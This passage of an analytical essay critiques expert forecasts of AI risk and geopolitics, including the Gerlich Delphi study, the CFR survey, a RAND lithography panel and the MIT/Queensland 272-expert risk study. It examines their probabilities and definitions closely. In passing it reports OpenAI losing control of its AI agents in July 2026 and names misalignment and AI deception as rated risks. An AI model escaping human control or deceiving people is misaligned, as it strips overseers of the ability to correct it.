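These delays are hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the panel's theory, that competition leaves no room for caution. But they were short, and there is no reason to assume that a company would accept a delay of a year. Pressure inside the companies may also be growing. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who think AI power is dangerously outrunning human control. A company that cautiously holds back a dangerous model is still competing if it continues to train stronger ones.

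The proposals for legislation also revived the argument about regulatory capture. In his November essay, Amodei suggested mandatory risk assessments, audits and limits on using new models to build their successors. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture" because start-ups, unlike large companies, cannot afford the costs. The British panel had feared that powerful companies would escape regulation, whereas Sacks accused them of seeking it, though both could be right about different rules.

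### What would settle the forecast

The panel's statement is very easy to fulfil as written. Suppose five leading developers each have a 2 per cent chance per year of a documented shortcut made to keep up with rivals, and that these chances are independent. The probability of at least one case between 2023 and 2040 is then:

P = 1 − (1 − 0.02)⁵ˣ¹⁷ = 1 − 0.98⁸⁵ ≈ 0.82

Even a forecaster who thought such shortcuts were rare would have had good reason to agree with the statement. To learn more from it, a scorer would have to define what counts as a shortcut and decide how to show that competition caused it. The summary's wording about major disasters needs a separate test.

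| Version of the forecast | Evidence that would settle it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A developer weakens a safety commitment because of rivals | Its earlier and later policies, with its own explanation of the change | Fulfilled by Anthropic in February 2026 |
| A developer skips or shortens necessary safety work because of rivals | An audit, inquiry or internal record that identifies the work and the reason | Reported by the press, but not established |
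| Such a shortcut causes a major disaster | An inquiry that traces many deaths or comparable damage to the shortcut | Not fulfilled |

The July incident at OpenAI does not meet the test for a disaster. Amodei regards it as a serious warning but notes that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. A scorer would also need evidence that OpenAI had neglected a safeguard to keep up with rivals, since a company can lose control of an experiment without rushing it.

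A clear test of the panel's view that states matter more than firms would be a government waiving a safety requirement, or telling a developer to ignore one, and citing competition with another country. So far, the best-documented change, Anthropic's, concerns competition between developers. Rivalry with China appears mostly as a reason not to slow down too much. Amodei, for example, opposes a general pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026) replies in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that safety will take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, and so probably requires an international agreement. China had already dismissed the September proposals as a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*.

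## AI and world politics: a three-round panel and a one-round survey

The British panel discussed rivalry between states mainly as a cause of careless AI development. Two larger projects, a three-round Delphi study and a one-round survey, forecast world politics more directly, including who will be able to build advanced AI, whether governments will agree on rules for it, and how it will affect the risk of conflict. The survey is easier to evaluate because its organisers published their questions and described how the answers were distributed.

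### Thirty specialists and 1,947 factors

In *Brace for Impact*, Gerlich (2024) of SBS Swiss Business School forecast how AI and geopolitics would change the world between 2025 and 2040. Gerlich recruited thirty senior specialists from organisations such as Microsoft, OpenAI, the World Bank and the World Economic Forum. None of the thirteen organisations Gerlich names is Chinese, Russian or Israeli, although all three countries' policies are among the main subjects.

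In the first round, the experts answered open questions and named 1,947 "sub-factors", about 65 each. The research team condensed these into themes and possible scenarios. In the second round, the experts judged which were most likely and most important. In the third, they saw the leading scenarios again and could confirm or change their views. Gerlich then combined the main uncertainties, such as the speed of AI adoption and the stability of alliances, into a grid of possible futures.

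The last step was a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value for each uncertain quantity from a range the researcher sets, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times, counting how often each outcome occurs.

| Forecast for 2040 | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI pushes unemployment to 40–50% | 90% |
| Governments cannot manage the consequences of that unemployment | 90% |
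| The resulting pressures lead to social unrest | 65% |
| Regulation fails to keep up with AI | 100% |
| AI and quantum computing increase security risks | 100% |
| The war between Russia and Ukraine expands | 70% |
| China's strategy raises the risk of conflict | 70% |
| Governments and societies are ready for these challenges | 10–15% |

The abstract and the conclusion give the last figure as 10 per cent.

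The unemployment forecast is extraordinary, given that even in the Great Depression, unemployment in the United States peaked at about 25 per cent. Gerlich does not specify which countries the forecast covers or how long the high rate would have to last. To support the forecast, Gerlich cites a McKinsey Global Institute estimate that machines could do nearly a third of the activities in 60 per cent of occupations. If those occupations are of average size, that is about a fifth of all work. The estimate also does not cover how many people would fail to find other jobs.

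### Where the probabilities come from

Gerlich does not report the spread of the experts' answers, a consensus criterion, or how many of the thirty experts took part in each round. The experts could therefore have been divided over a forecast reported as 70 per cent.

It is unclear whether the probabilities come from the panel or the simulation. Gerlich describes "agreed-upon probabilities" from the third round, but also writes that the modelling quantified how likely the scenarios were. The probabilities are unlikely to be the share of experts who expected each event, because 65 per cent of thirty people is not a whole number.

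The simulation inputs are missing too. Gerlich names the kinds of variable involved, such as adoption rates and economic growth, but not the ranges or how the variables affect one another. Thousands of runs cannot make up for poor inputs. If a simulation of N runs gives an outcome probability *p*, the random error in that figure is about:

√( p(1 − p) / N )

With a probability of 0.65 and 10,000 runs, the standard error is about half a percentage point. But if the experts' estimate is 20 points too high, the simulation's result will also be about 20 points too high, and more runs won't correct it.

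Outsiders probably can't check these findings now. Gerlich offers supporting data on request, but the study's rules required the team to delete all responses after a year. Gerlich submitted the paper in June 2024, so the responses should have been deleted by mid-2025. SBS Swiss Business School's own summary, *2023/2024 Study on Future Societal Scenario for 2025–2040* (2025), repeats the main findings without adding data.

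### Certainty and vague outcomes

A probability of 100 per cent leaves no room for error. One common scoring rule penalises a forecaster by −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability they gave to what actually happened. If an event does not happen, the penalty is 2.3 for someone who gave it a 90 per cent chance, 4.6 for someone who gave it 99 per cent, and infinite for someone who gave it 100 per cent. No later success can offset an infinite penalty. If the panel's figure is a mean, it implies that every expert was certain, because a single answer of 99 would have pulled it below 100.

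Gerlich's 100 per cent chance of greater security risks is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the forecast. The paper attributes these risks to global security systems becoming more vulnerable, which it gives a 60 per cent chance. A certain outcome can't depend on something that may not happen, so the risks must have other causes that the forecast omits.

Many of the outcomes are too vague to score. The panel gave a 70 per cent chance that nationalism would cause "increased anxiety", and the same figure for Russian, Israeli and Chinese policy. To score such a forecast, a scorer would need a named survey, a population, a starting level and a minimum rise, and would also have to show that the stated cause, such as Chinese policy, produced the rise.

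The forecast that China's strategy will *raise the risk* of conflict is similarly hard to resolve, because whether a war happens by 2040 would not show whether the risk had gone up. A resolvable question would be whether Chinese and American forces will exchange fire and kill at least ten people before 2041.

The forecast about Ukraine is closer to being testable but still ambiguous. North Korean soldiers joined the fighting on Russia's side within weeks of the paper's publication. That counts as an expansion of the war on a generous reading, but a strict reading would require fighting to spread to another country.

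### Multiplying probabilities along a chain

Many of Gerlich's forecasts form chains in which one event leads to another. AI causes mass unemployment, unemployment causes unrest, and unrest may escalate into conflict abroad. The probability that two events both happen is:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

P(B | A), the conditional probability of B, is how likely B is if A happens. The paper does not make clear whether 65 per cent is the chance of unrest if there is mass unemployment, or the chance that both happen. Given a 90 per cent chance of mass unemployment, the first reading puts the chance of both at 0.9 × 0.65, or 58.5 per cent. Under the second, the chance of unrest once mass unemployment has happened is 0.65 / 0.9, or about 72 per cent.

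Neither figure is the total probability of unrest, which could also happen without mass unemployment. If *q* is the chance of unrest in that case, and 65 per cent is the conditional figure, then:

P(unrest) = 0.9 × 0.65 + 0.1*q*

This gives a total between 58.5 and 68.5 per cent, depending on *q*.

The difference is small here because mass unemployment is so likely on Gerlich's figures. It is much larger in the forecast about Russia, where the paper gives a 50 per cent chance that Russia becomes isolated and a 70 per cent chance of more anxiety "due to this isolation". This anxiety can occur only if Russia becomes isolated, so its overall chance can't exceed 50 per cent. The 70 per cent must therefore be the chance of anxiety if Russia becomes isolated, which makes the chance of both 35 per cent.

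Gerlich seems to have already multiplied the probabilities for at least one other figure. The paper gives a 90 per cent chance of rapid progress in medicine and technology, a 60 per cent chance of better healthcare as a result, and a 54 per cent chance of greater inequality in access to care. Every other probability in the paper is a multiple of five, and 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. This may be a coincidence, but if it isn't, the paper mixes conditional and joint probabilities without labelling them.

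Longer chains of events quickly become less likely. Gerlich gives no probability that unrest will escalate into conflict abroad, but if it were 20 per cent, the whole chain would have a probability of 0.585 × 0.2, or about 12 per cent. Gerlich attaches the 65 per cent to social unrest in the results section, but to "internal conflicts that might spill over into international tensions" in the conclusion. A hurried reader could easily think that the panel had forecast a 65 per cent chance of war.

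### The Council on Foreign Relations survey

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, surveyed its members and people from partner institutes between 30 April and 16 June 2026. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports 362 responses, 237 of which covered every section. Respondents answered once, without seeing the group's answers, so this was not a Delphi study.

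The main questions used two sliders from 0 to 100. On one, respondents placed the world of 2035 between common AI rules with enforcement and a separate set of rules in each major country. More than 80 per cent chose the half nearer to separate rules. With the scale arranged so that 100 means common rules with enforcement, the mean was 32 and the median 29. These numbers are positions on a scale, so a median of 29 does not mean a 29 per cent chance that countries will agree on rules.

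The other slider was about who will be able to build frontier AI, the most advanced systems of the time. It ran from "highly concentrated", with two or three actors, to "widely distributed", with dozens. Of the respondents, 46 per cent expected concentration and 54 per cent expected distribution. The answers clustered towards the two ends, and only 10 per cent of respondents chose a score between 40 and 60.

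Respondents also rated how seven events would change their forecasts if they happened within the next three years.

| Event | Effect that respondents expected |
|---|---|
| State takes over a leading AI lab | Over 60% expect more concentrated capability |
| Serious AI accident | Over 60% expect more concentrated capability, and over 70% more coherent governance |
| Open-source model matches the frontier | Over 65% expect capability to spread |
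| Countries of the Global South train frontier models together | Over 65% expect capability to spread |
| Conflict or acute crisis between the United States and China | 53% expect more concentrated capability, and 53% more fragmented governance |
| Binding international treaty | 43% expect more concentrated capability, and over 70% more coherent governance |
| Large protests against AI | 54% expect little effect on capability; 44% expect more coherent governance |

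The answer about coherent governance is less informative, because a binding treaty is itself a form of coherent governance and most respondents would naturally expect it to help. The answer about concentration is more surprising. Brandt and Segal suggest that respondents may have imagined something like a Cold War arms-control agreement, which would limit how many actors could have the technology.

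These forecasts are clearly conditional, so they avoid the ambiguity in Gerlich's chains. But CFR did not ask respondents how likely each event was, so their answers can't be used to estimate the chance that an accident will happen and lead to better governance. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal overstate the result by writing that more than 70 per cent consider a serious accident the most likely trigger for change. In the questionnaire, CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*, respondents rated each event separately and did not choose the most likely trigger.

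The survey's figure for institutions also can't be compared directly with the one in *Brace for Impact*. The survey found that 5 per cent of CFR's respondents expected domestic institutions to keep pace with AI, which is a share of people, while Gerlich gives a 10–15 per cent chance that governments are ready. If every respondent had thought there was a 40 per cent chance that institutions would keep pace, the share expecting it could have been zero.

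### Who answered

CFR describes the results as expert expectations and does not claim that they represent a wider population. Of the respondents who gave their details, 84 per cent were based in North America and only 3 per cent, about seven people, in East Asia and the Pacific. The survey therefore gives a mostly American view of rivalry with China and of what poorer countries can achieve. On a five-point scale of familiarity, 73 per cent rated themselves 4 or 5 for international relations, but only 39 per cent did so for technical developments in AI.

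Age affected the overall result. Only 32 per cent of respondents aged 65 or over expected concentration, compared with 53 per cent of those aged 50 to 64 and 61 per cent of those aged 35 to 49. The oldest group made up 41 per cent of those who gave their age. If it had made up less than about 28 per cent of the sample, a majority would have expected concentration, because about 57 per cent of the two younger groups combined did. The published results don't show why age matters. Older respondents may know less about the cost of building AI, or they may remember other technologies that only a few people controlled at first but that later spread.

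### What a second round could have revealed

Brandt and Segal think the split reflects two views of how AI will develop. One group expects scaling laws to hold, meaning that larger models trained with more data and computing power will keep getting predictably better. Frontier AI would then remain too expensive for most developers. The other group expects technical advances to make frontier AI smaller and cheaper. This explanation is a plausible guess, but respondents were not asked to explain their slider scores.

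Part of the split may come from the wording. The questionnaire did not define an "actor", so respondents with the same forecast could land in different camps. For example, two respondents might both expect fifteen companies at the frontier in 2035, all of them American or Chinese. One counts countries, gets two actors, and gives a score of 0. If the other counts companies and takes "dozens" to mean 36, their score would be about 37 with the numbers spaced evenly along the slider, or about 67 with the numbers spaced by ratio, so that each doubling covers the same distance.

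A facilitator could have tested this in a second round by defining the term and asking for a number, such as how many companies will be within six months of the leader. If the two camps gave similar numbers, most of the apparent disagreement would have come from the scale. The original questionnaire also asked respondents to choose between descriptions such as a US–China duopoly and "genuine multipolarity" with at least five actors. Even without another round, comparing those choices with the slider scores would show how many people expected a duopoly of countries but still scored capability as widely spread.

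If the numbers still differed, the facilitator could send each camp the other's reasons. People who expect cheaper AI to spread capability would have to account for the survey's definition of the frontier, under which cheap copies of last year's best model don't count if the leaders have moved on. Cheaper training also helps the richest companies, which can use their savings to train bigger models. Frontier capability would spread only if extra spending brought smaller and smaller gains or something else held the leaders back. People who expect concentration would have to explain why theft, open publication or state funding wouldn't let others catch up.

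The split might well have survived, but the facilitator would have known whether it concerned training costs, export controls or something else. A later round could also have tested the conditional forecasts. OpenAI's loss of control over its AI agents in July 2026 became public five weeks after the survey closed. CFR could have asked the same people whether they considered it a serious accident, and whether they had changed their forecasts in the direction they had predicted.

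### Two panels with narrower questions

A small American panel shows how to state such forecasts more clearly and how little a discussion may change them. In 2025, *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reported on a three-hour workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy. The workshop followed the IDEA protocol, so participants discussed their estimates before revising them.

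The question was whether a project led by the US government would build and acquire the first AI system that speeds up AI research tenfold. To count as leading the project, the government had to decide when development started and stopped, and obtain the finished model. In principle, the speed-up could be tested by having some research teams work for ten weeks without modern AI and others for one week with the new system. Judges would then compare the results without knowing which was which.

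The participants gave an average probability of 34 per cent, assuming that such a system first appears in the United States by 2035. The policy experts averaged 40 per cent and the forecasters 28. The average 90 per cent confidence interval was wide, running from 11 to 61 per cent. Participants considered a consortium of laboratories the most likely arrangement, at 14 per cent, and gave only 4 per cent to nationalising a company partway through. The latter figure is a rough guide to the likelihood of one of the events in CFR's list, though CFR's version also included other forms of direct state control.

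The participants also gave a 46 per cent chance that the military or intelligence agencies would control a government-led project. According to the report, this figure applies only if such a project exists, so multiplying 0.34 by 0.46 gives a chance of about 16 per cent that a military or intelligence project builds the first such system. This result also applies only if the system appears in the United States by 2035.

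Before forecasting, participants saw data on 35 earlier American innovations. The government had led 78 per cent of the megaprojects but only 23 per cent of past AI developments, so forecasts depended heavily on which past cases participants considered most relevant. Participants who thought a government project likely pointed to the military threat from China. Reasons for doubt included tight budgets, a preference for private enterprise and the possibility that AI would advance too quickly for the government to react.

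Hearing the other side in discussion does not seem to have brought the participants much closer together. Their first and final estimates were closely related, with an R² of 0.9, where 1 would mean that the first estimates predicted the final ones perfectly. R² would be 1 even if all eleven had added ten points, so it can miss a shift that everyone shares. A second round of CFR's survey might likewise have explained the split without closing it.

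The other panel made forecasts that can be checked against events. RAND's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* compares a Delphi panel with a crowd of online forecasters on whether China can make its own lithography machines. These machines use light to print circuits onto silicon, and American export controls target them because advanced AI chips depend on them. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *China's Lithography Leap* gives the crowd's two questions. One was whether, before 1 January 2026, a Chinese organisation would produce immersion deep-ultraviolet machines that can process at least 140 wafers an hour. The other was whether, by 1 January 2030, one would produce the more advanced extreme-ultraviolet machines that can process at least 90 wafers an hour.

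The Delphi panel was slightly more accurate, according to a summary by ThinkTankWeekly (2026). But only the first deadline had passed when RAND published its report in May 2026, and one outcome can't show which method is better. If the answer was no, the more accurate group was the one that had given the lower probability.

The answer appears to have been no, though not by much. In July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun making immersion machines for the first time. According to RANE's *China mass production of immersion DUV lithography machines begins* (2026), planned shipments were about five machines in 2026 and roughly twenty in 2027.

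A month earlier, Low, Turner and Dean (2026) had argued in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* that forecasts of commercial-scale production should start from the mid-2030s, based on the history of the Dutch manufacturer ASML. They may still be right despite the news, since five machines a year may be well below commercial scale. RAND's question specified a speed for the machines but no minimum number, so a single machine that was fast enough could have settled it.

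## The 272-expert study of AI risks, 2025–2026

Between September and November 2025, Saeri and colleagues, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, questioned 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks from AI. Of these experts, 214 (79 per cent) completed all three rounds. Gerlich's panel also had three rounds but only thirty members, and the CFR survey had hundreds of respondents but only one round. The results were published in June 2026. The study's best-known finding is that the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 if nobody takes new precautions. This finding is easy to misread because the study defines "catastrophic" very broadly.

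### The panel

The team recruited the panel by writing to people in its own database, asking recruits to nominate colleagues, using professional networks, and publishing a self-nomination form. Panel members needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI governance and risk. About 45 per cent of those who named their type of employer worked at universities, and nine people worked at frontier AI companies. Of those who gave a region, 79 per cent were in Europe or North America. Many panel members are among the paper's 188 authors, and the prospect of authorship may have helped keep dropout low.

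Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than other experts. The design may have strengthened this effect, because members rated only the risks on which they claimed expertise, and experts may have chosen to study a risk because they already thought it serious. The number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

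### Spreading 100 points

For each risk in each of two scenarios, the experts divided 100 points among negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic harm. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue as they are and add no precautions specific to AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

The team averaged the points at each level across the experts. It also calculated a mean severity from 1 to 5. If *p*₁ to *p*₅ are the shares of points given to the five levels, then:

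mean severity = *p*₁ + 2*p*₂ + 3*p*₃ + 4*p*₄ + 5*p*₅

One risk can have a higher mean severity than another but a lower chance of catastrophe. If an expert gives all 100 points to severe harm, the mean is 4.0 and the chance of catastrophe is zero. If the expert instead splits the points equally between minor and catastrophic harm, the mean falls to 3.5 but the chance of catastrophe rises to 50 per cent.

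The points only make sense as probabilities if they refer to the worst level that harm reaches by 2030. Some experts seem to have divided them by how common they expected each kind of incident to be. One, writing about the loss of human agency, predicted "frequent minor harms, with occasional substantial/severe cases". If there are 1,000 independent incidents a year and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being catastrophic, an expert who thinks in shares of incidents would give catastrophic harm 0.1 points. But the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99 per cent. This misunderstanding would make the panel's figures too low.

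Another bias probably pushes the estimates up. People who divide probability among several levels tend to give some to each, and someone with no idea might give every level 20 points. This may partly explain why no risk fell below 5 per cent, even with mitigations.

### The results in both scenarios

The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030.

| Risk | Experts | Business as usual | 95% interval | Pragmatic mitigations |
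|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | 125 | about 17% | – | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities, such as deception or weapon design, that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or an AI system's own behaviour. "Misalignment" means that a system acts against human goals or values. With mitigations, only five risks stayed above 10 per cent. Three of them are in the table, and the others were environmental harm, at 12 per cent, and inequality and unemployment, at 11. No risk fell below 5 per cent, so the figure for false information must be between 5 and 10.

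The 95 per cent intervals describe the uncertainty in the panel's average, but they also allow a rough estimate of how far apart the experts were. For *n* experts, the standard deviation of their answers is approximately:

SD ≈ √*n* × (upper limit − lower limit) / 3.92

The standard deviation is about 20 points for false information and competitive dynamics, 26 for dangerous capabilities, and 29 for weapons and power centralization. Nobody could give fewer than zero points, so a standard deviation of 20 around an average of 12.8 means that some experts gave catastrophic harm far more than the average, while most probably gave it less than the average. Reporting the median as well would have been useful. Saeri and colleagues note that, on severity, experts disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe.

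Several public accounts of the results are wrong. MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, an interactive chart, labels the figures as the percentage of experts "who chose Catastrophic", but they are average numbers of points. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) lists the five risks with the highest mean severity as if they also had the highest chances of catastrophe. False information has the fifth-highest mean severity, at 3.44, but misalignment has a higher chance of catastrophe than false information. The differences in mean severity among the five are also small, and the top three all score 3.49.

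### What counts as a catastrophe

The severity scale covers ten areas of harm, each with its own threshold for "catastrophic". More than a million deaths would qualify, as would losses of more than $100 billion. The intangible thresholds include "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in", a total surveillance state, and a breakdown of society in which people can no longer discern facts. According to MIT FutureTech, the MIT group involved in the study, experts had to use the highest level that applied if several types of harm were possible. An outcome therefore counted as catastrophic if it met the threshold in any one area.

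The 12.8 per cent for false information could therefore describe very different expectations. One expert might fear a pandemic in which a million people die because they believe false medical advice, another might fear scams and bad decisions that cost $100 billion, and a third might fear civil wars. The published average does not show how the probability is divided among these outcomes. Axios reports a one-in-five chance of harm "that could kill millions", but the underlying figure for dangerous capabilities also includes outcomes in which nobody dies.

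The financial threshold of $100 billion over five years, or $20 billion a year, is by far the easiest to reach. One expert estimated that scams cost around $10 billion a year in Australia alone and concluded that the worldwide total was already well above the catastrophic level. The same argument appears in comments about fraud and cyberattacks, though they are anonymous and may come from the same person. An expert who reasons this way should give catastrophic harm nearly all 100 points.

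A few such answers would have a large effect. If 5 of the 71 experts on false information gave catastrophic harm 80 points and the other 66 gave it just under 8, the average would be 12.8 and the standard deviation about 18, close to the estimate above. The 66 would then think a catastrophe less likely than the average suggests, while the other 5 would believe it was already happening.

The scale also ignores benefits. As one expert pointed out, if a million software engineers who earn $100,000 each lose a year's work, the loss is $100 billion and counts as catastrophic, even if society is flourishing. Another asked whether to count all harm connected with AI or only the harm beyond what would have happened without it. The instructions did not settle this. The distinction matters a great deal for scams and false information, which existed long before AI.

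Vasco Grilo raised a similar objection in a comment on the announcement by Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*. Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk instead of only AI. If the probabilities would hardly change, AI may not have increased the risks, and experts may associate the risks with AI only because AI is becoming part of everything. The objection is a good one, and a control group could have tested it by rating the same harms from any cause. It applies less to misalignment, which cannot happen without AI.

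The thresholds for catastrophic harm are not equally serious. Treating a million deaths as equivalent to $100 billion values each death at $100,000, about a hundredth of the figure American regulators typically use. Saeri and colleagues suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. After a pilot test with six experts, they raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion because some risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage every year. This left a gap between severe losses, which end at $10 billion, and catastrophic ones, so an expert who expects a loss of $50 billion has no correct level to choose.

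### Overlapping risks

The study's "false information" category covers only what AI systems generate or spread inadvertently. The study puts deliberate campaigns under "disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale", scams under "fraud", and filter bubbles under "loss of consensus reality". But many experts' comments on false information discuss fraudsters, propaganda and governments that stay in power by lying, so the 12.8 per cent probably includes harm that belongs to other categories.

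These categories differ more clearly in the answers to a question about general concerns, which let all 272 experts choose, from 24 risks, up to three that worried them most, including risks outside their own fields. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, but only 26.8 per cent of the experts chose it. Power centralization followed at 23.5 per cent, then disinformation and influence at 22.1 per cent, with loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities tied at 21.6 per cent. False information was not in the top five. The panel seems to have worried more about manipulation and the loss of shared facts than about unintentional errors by AI systems.

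The dangerous capabilities category also overlaps with the weapons and cyberattacks category. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both. But in their supplement, they describe the list of risks as designed to be mutually exclusive.

Because of these overlaps, the probabilities cannot simply be combined. If 18 risks each had an independent 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 per cent. If all the experts had the same few disasters in mind, it could be as low as 21.5 per cent, the highest figure for any single risk. The study did not collect estimates of the overall chance, and its authors warn against inferring that it is high.

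### What the fall for competitive dynamics shows

"Competitive dynamics" means a race among developers or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe or error-prone systems. The panel put the chance that such a race causes catastrophic harm at 16.6 per cent, falling to 7 per cent with pragmatic mitigations. The British panel forecast something different. An expert could be certain that developers will trade safety for speed and still put the chance of catastrophic harm at only a few per cent, because most shortcuts might cause limited damage.

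The fall of almost 60 per cent is proportionally larger than those for dangerous capabilities, weapons, misalignment and power centralization, which were between about 39 and 47 per cent. Saeri and colleagues note that a risk with a higher starting figure has more room to fall. But dangerous capabilities started higher than competitive dynamics and fell by about the same number of points, so this cannot fully explain the difference. Experts on competition may believe that modest measures would help a lot. One suggested that developers could form a mutual insurance company, owned by the firms it insures, to police its members and set minimum safety standards, but was less hopeful about rivalry between countries. Another compared AI with the car and chemical industries, and expected firms to release models even when they knew serious harm was probable.

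The comparison cannot show whether developers will actually take precautions. In the mitigation scenario, organisations and governments are already making an effort, whereas the main fear about a race is that they won't. Nor did the experts estimate how likely each scenario was. If *w* is the chance of pragmatic mitigations, and business as usual is the only alternative, the overall chance of catastrophe from competition, in per cent, is:

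P = 7*w* + 16.6(1 − *w*)

This gives 11.8 per cent if mitigations have a 50 per cent chance, and 14.7 per cent if they have a 20 per cent chance. It also leaves out the possibility that developers will drop existing safeguards, as Anthropic did about three months after the last round when it dropped its promise to pause.

The fall is also weak evidence that slower development would make AI safer, because the scenario does not mention speed. The team kept the description short because it feared that specific figures, such as a share of national income, would influence the answers. Experts therefore imagined different measures, and the 7 per cent is an average over many policies. In comments on other risks, one expert attributed much of the benefit of mitigations to slower AI progress, another included limits on computing power and compulsory tests before release, and a third assumed that mitigations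 would not affect competition between companies.

Some of the fall may come from how the team asked the question. An expert who has just rated a world without new precautions will naturally choose lower numbers for a world with them, and average severity did fall for all 24 risks. One panel member wondered how much bias there was in "a shift of a round number like 5-10%".

The 16.6 per cent may understate the effects of competition. Experts also mentioned race pressures as a cause of other severe risks, so some of the resulting harm may be counted under misalignment or dangerous capabilities. In the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), Slattery argues that competition gives companies and governments little incentive to slow down or invest enough in safety. This is a reasonable interpretation of the experts' comments, but they did not rate those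 incentives directly.

### Who is vulnerable and who is responsible

The experts also rated seven groups, on scales from 1 to 5, for their vulnerability to each risk and their responsibility for addressing it.

| Group | Typical median for vulnerability | Typical median for responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| AI users | 4–5 | at most 3 |
| Other people affected by AI | 4–5 | 2–3 |
| Developers of general-purpose AI | 3–4 | 4–5 |
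| Governments, regulators and standards bodies | – | 4–5 |
| Providers of computing power and data | 2 | comparatively low |

The remaining groups were developers of specialised AI and "deployers", the organisations that put AI systems to use. The panel considered information, national security and finance the most vulnerable of 14 economic sectors.

Agreement was strongest at the top of the scale, where the panel met the study's consensus rule for 81 per cent of the vulnerability ratings with a median of 5, compared with only 14 per cent of those with a median of 3. The rule may explain part of this difference. Its condition that most answers equal the median is easier to meet at 5, because no answer can be higher and so about half or more must be 5. But its condition that nearly all answers fall within one point of the median is harder to meet there, because only 4 and 5 qualify, instead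 of three ratings.

The experts' comments show that they disagreed partly about what responsibility means. The team defined it as a combination of obligation, ability to act and causal influence, but asked for a single rating. One expert rated regulators "minimally responsible" for fraud, arguing that a regulator makes others deal with the risk, much as a judge is not responsible for crimes. Another compared general-purpose AI to a knife and blamed the user. A third thought cloud companies deserved a higher rating because they decide which models and safety tools to offer and at what price. Saeri and colleagues recognise that better data would not resolve most of these disputes.

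Broad sector groups also caused problems. The panel rated "accommodation, food, and other services" as having low vulnerability, but this sector includes religious and civic organisations. One expert objected that attacks on these organisations can be especially harmful, citing a breach at the International Committee of the Red Cross that exposed data on more than 515,000 vulnerable people.

In other industries too, the people who suffer harm are often not the ones who can prevent it. Airline passengers do not inspect the engines, but regulation and the threat of lawsuits push airlines to inspect them properly. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the project's public summary, attributes to the experts the view that AI needs enforceable rules and that some risks require international coordination. Some panel members did argue for regulation, but these recommendations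 are mainly the authors' own, since the study never asked the panel to compare policies or judge whether they would work.

### What happened between rounds

Saeri and colleagues have released their data, but the paper does not report how much answers changed between rounds. It therefore does not show whether feedback brought the panel closer to agreement, or whether the 58 people who dropped out had different views from those who stayed.

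Experts received unusually full feedback: charts of the group's ratings, their colleagues' anonymous comments and summaries of those comments written by a language model. After reading the comments, one expert raised their rating of schools' vulnerability to networks of interacting AI systems from minimal to high. Another revised scores for competitive dynamics after deciding that severe harm could often be traced to rushed development. Others kept their ratings, including one who accepted that "it may not be consensus" but still considered every group highly vulnerable to false information. The supplement contains only a selection of comments, so it cannot show how common such changes were.

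Two features of the procedure may have limited how much the experts changed their answers. The questionnaire automatically filled in each expert's earlier answers, so keeping them took the least effort. The experts may also have had only one chance to revise their severity ratings after seeing feedback. The supplement's example of feedback on vulnerability comes from the second and third rounds, but its example for severity comes only from the third.

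### Why tournament estimates are much lower

Saeri and colleagues report that forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent for an AI catastrophe by 2030. The panel's estimate of 21.5 per cent for dangerous capabilities is about 60 times the top of that range.

Different definitions could explain much of the gap. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which supplied these estimates, counted only events that kill about 800 million people and did not count financial losses. If each tripling of the death toll halved the chance of reaching it, raising the threshold from one million deaths to 800 million would cut the probability by a factor of about 68, enough to explain the difference by itself. Nobody knows the true rate, but the example shows that the two sets of figures need not conflict.

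The choice of forecasters also affects the estimates. In the tournament, superforecasters gave the lowest figure and AI specialists the highest. The two differed by a factor of 35 on the same question, so differences in definition cannot explain that part of the gap. Specialists may understand dangers that generalists miss, or they may be more alarmed than the evidence justifies. The 272 panel members resemble the tournament's specialists, but many volunteered for a study of AI risk. They also answered about three years later, after rapid progress in AI, so some of the difference may reflect new evidence.

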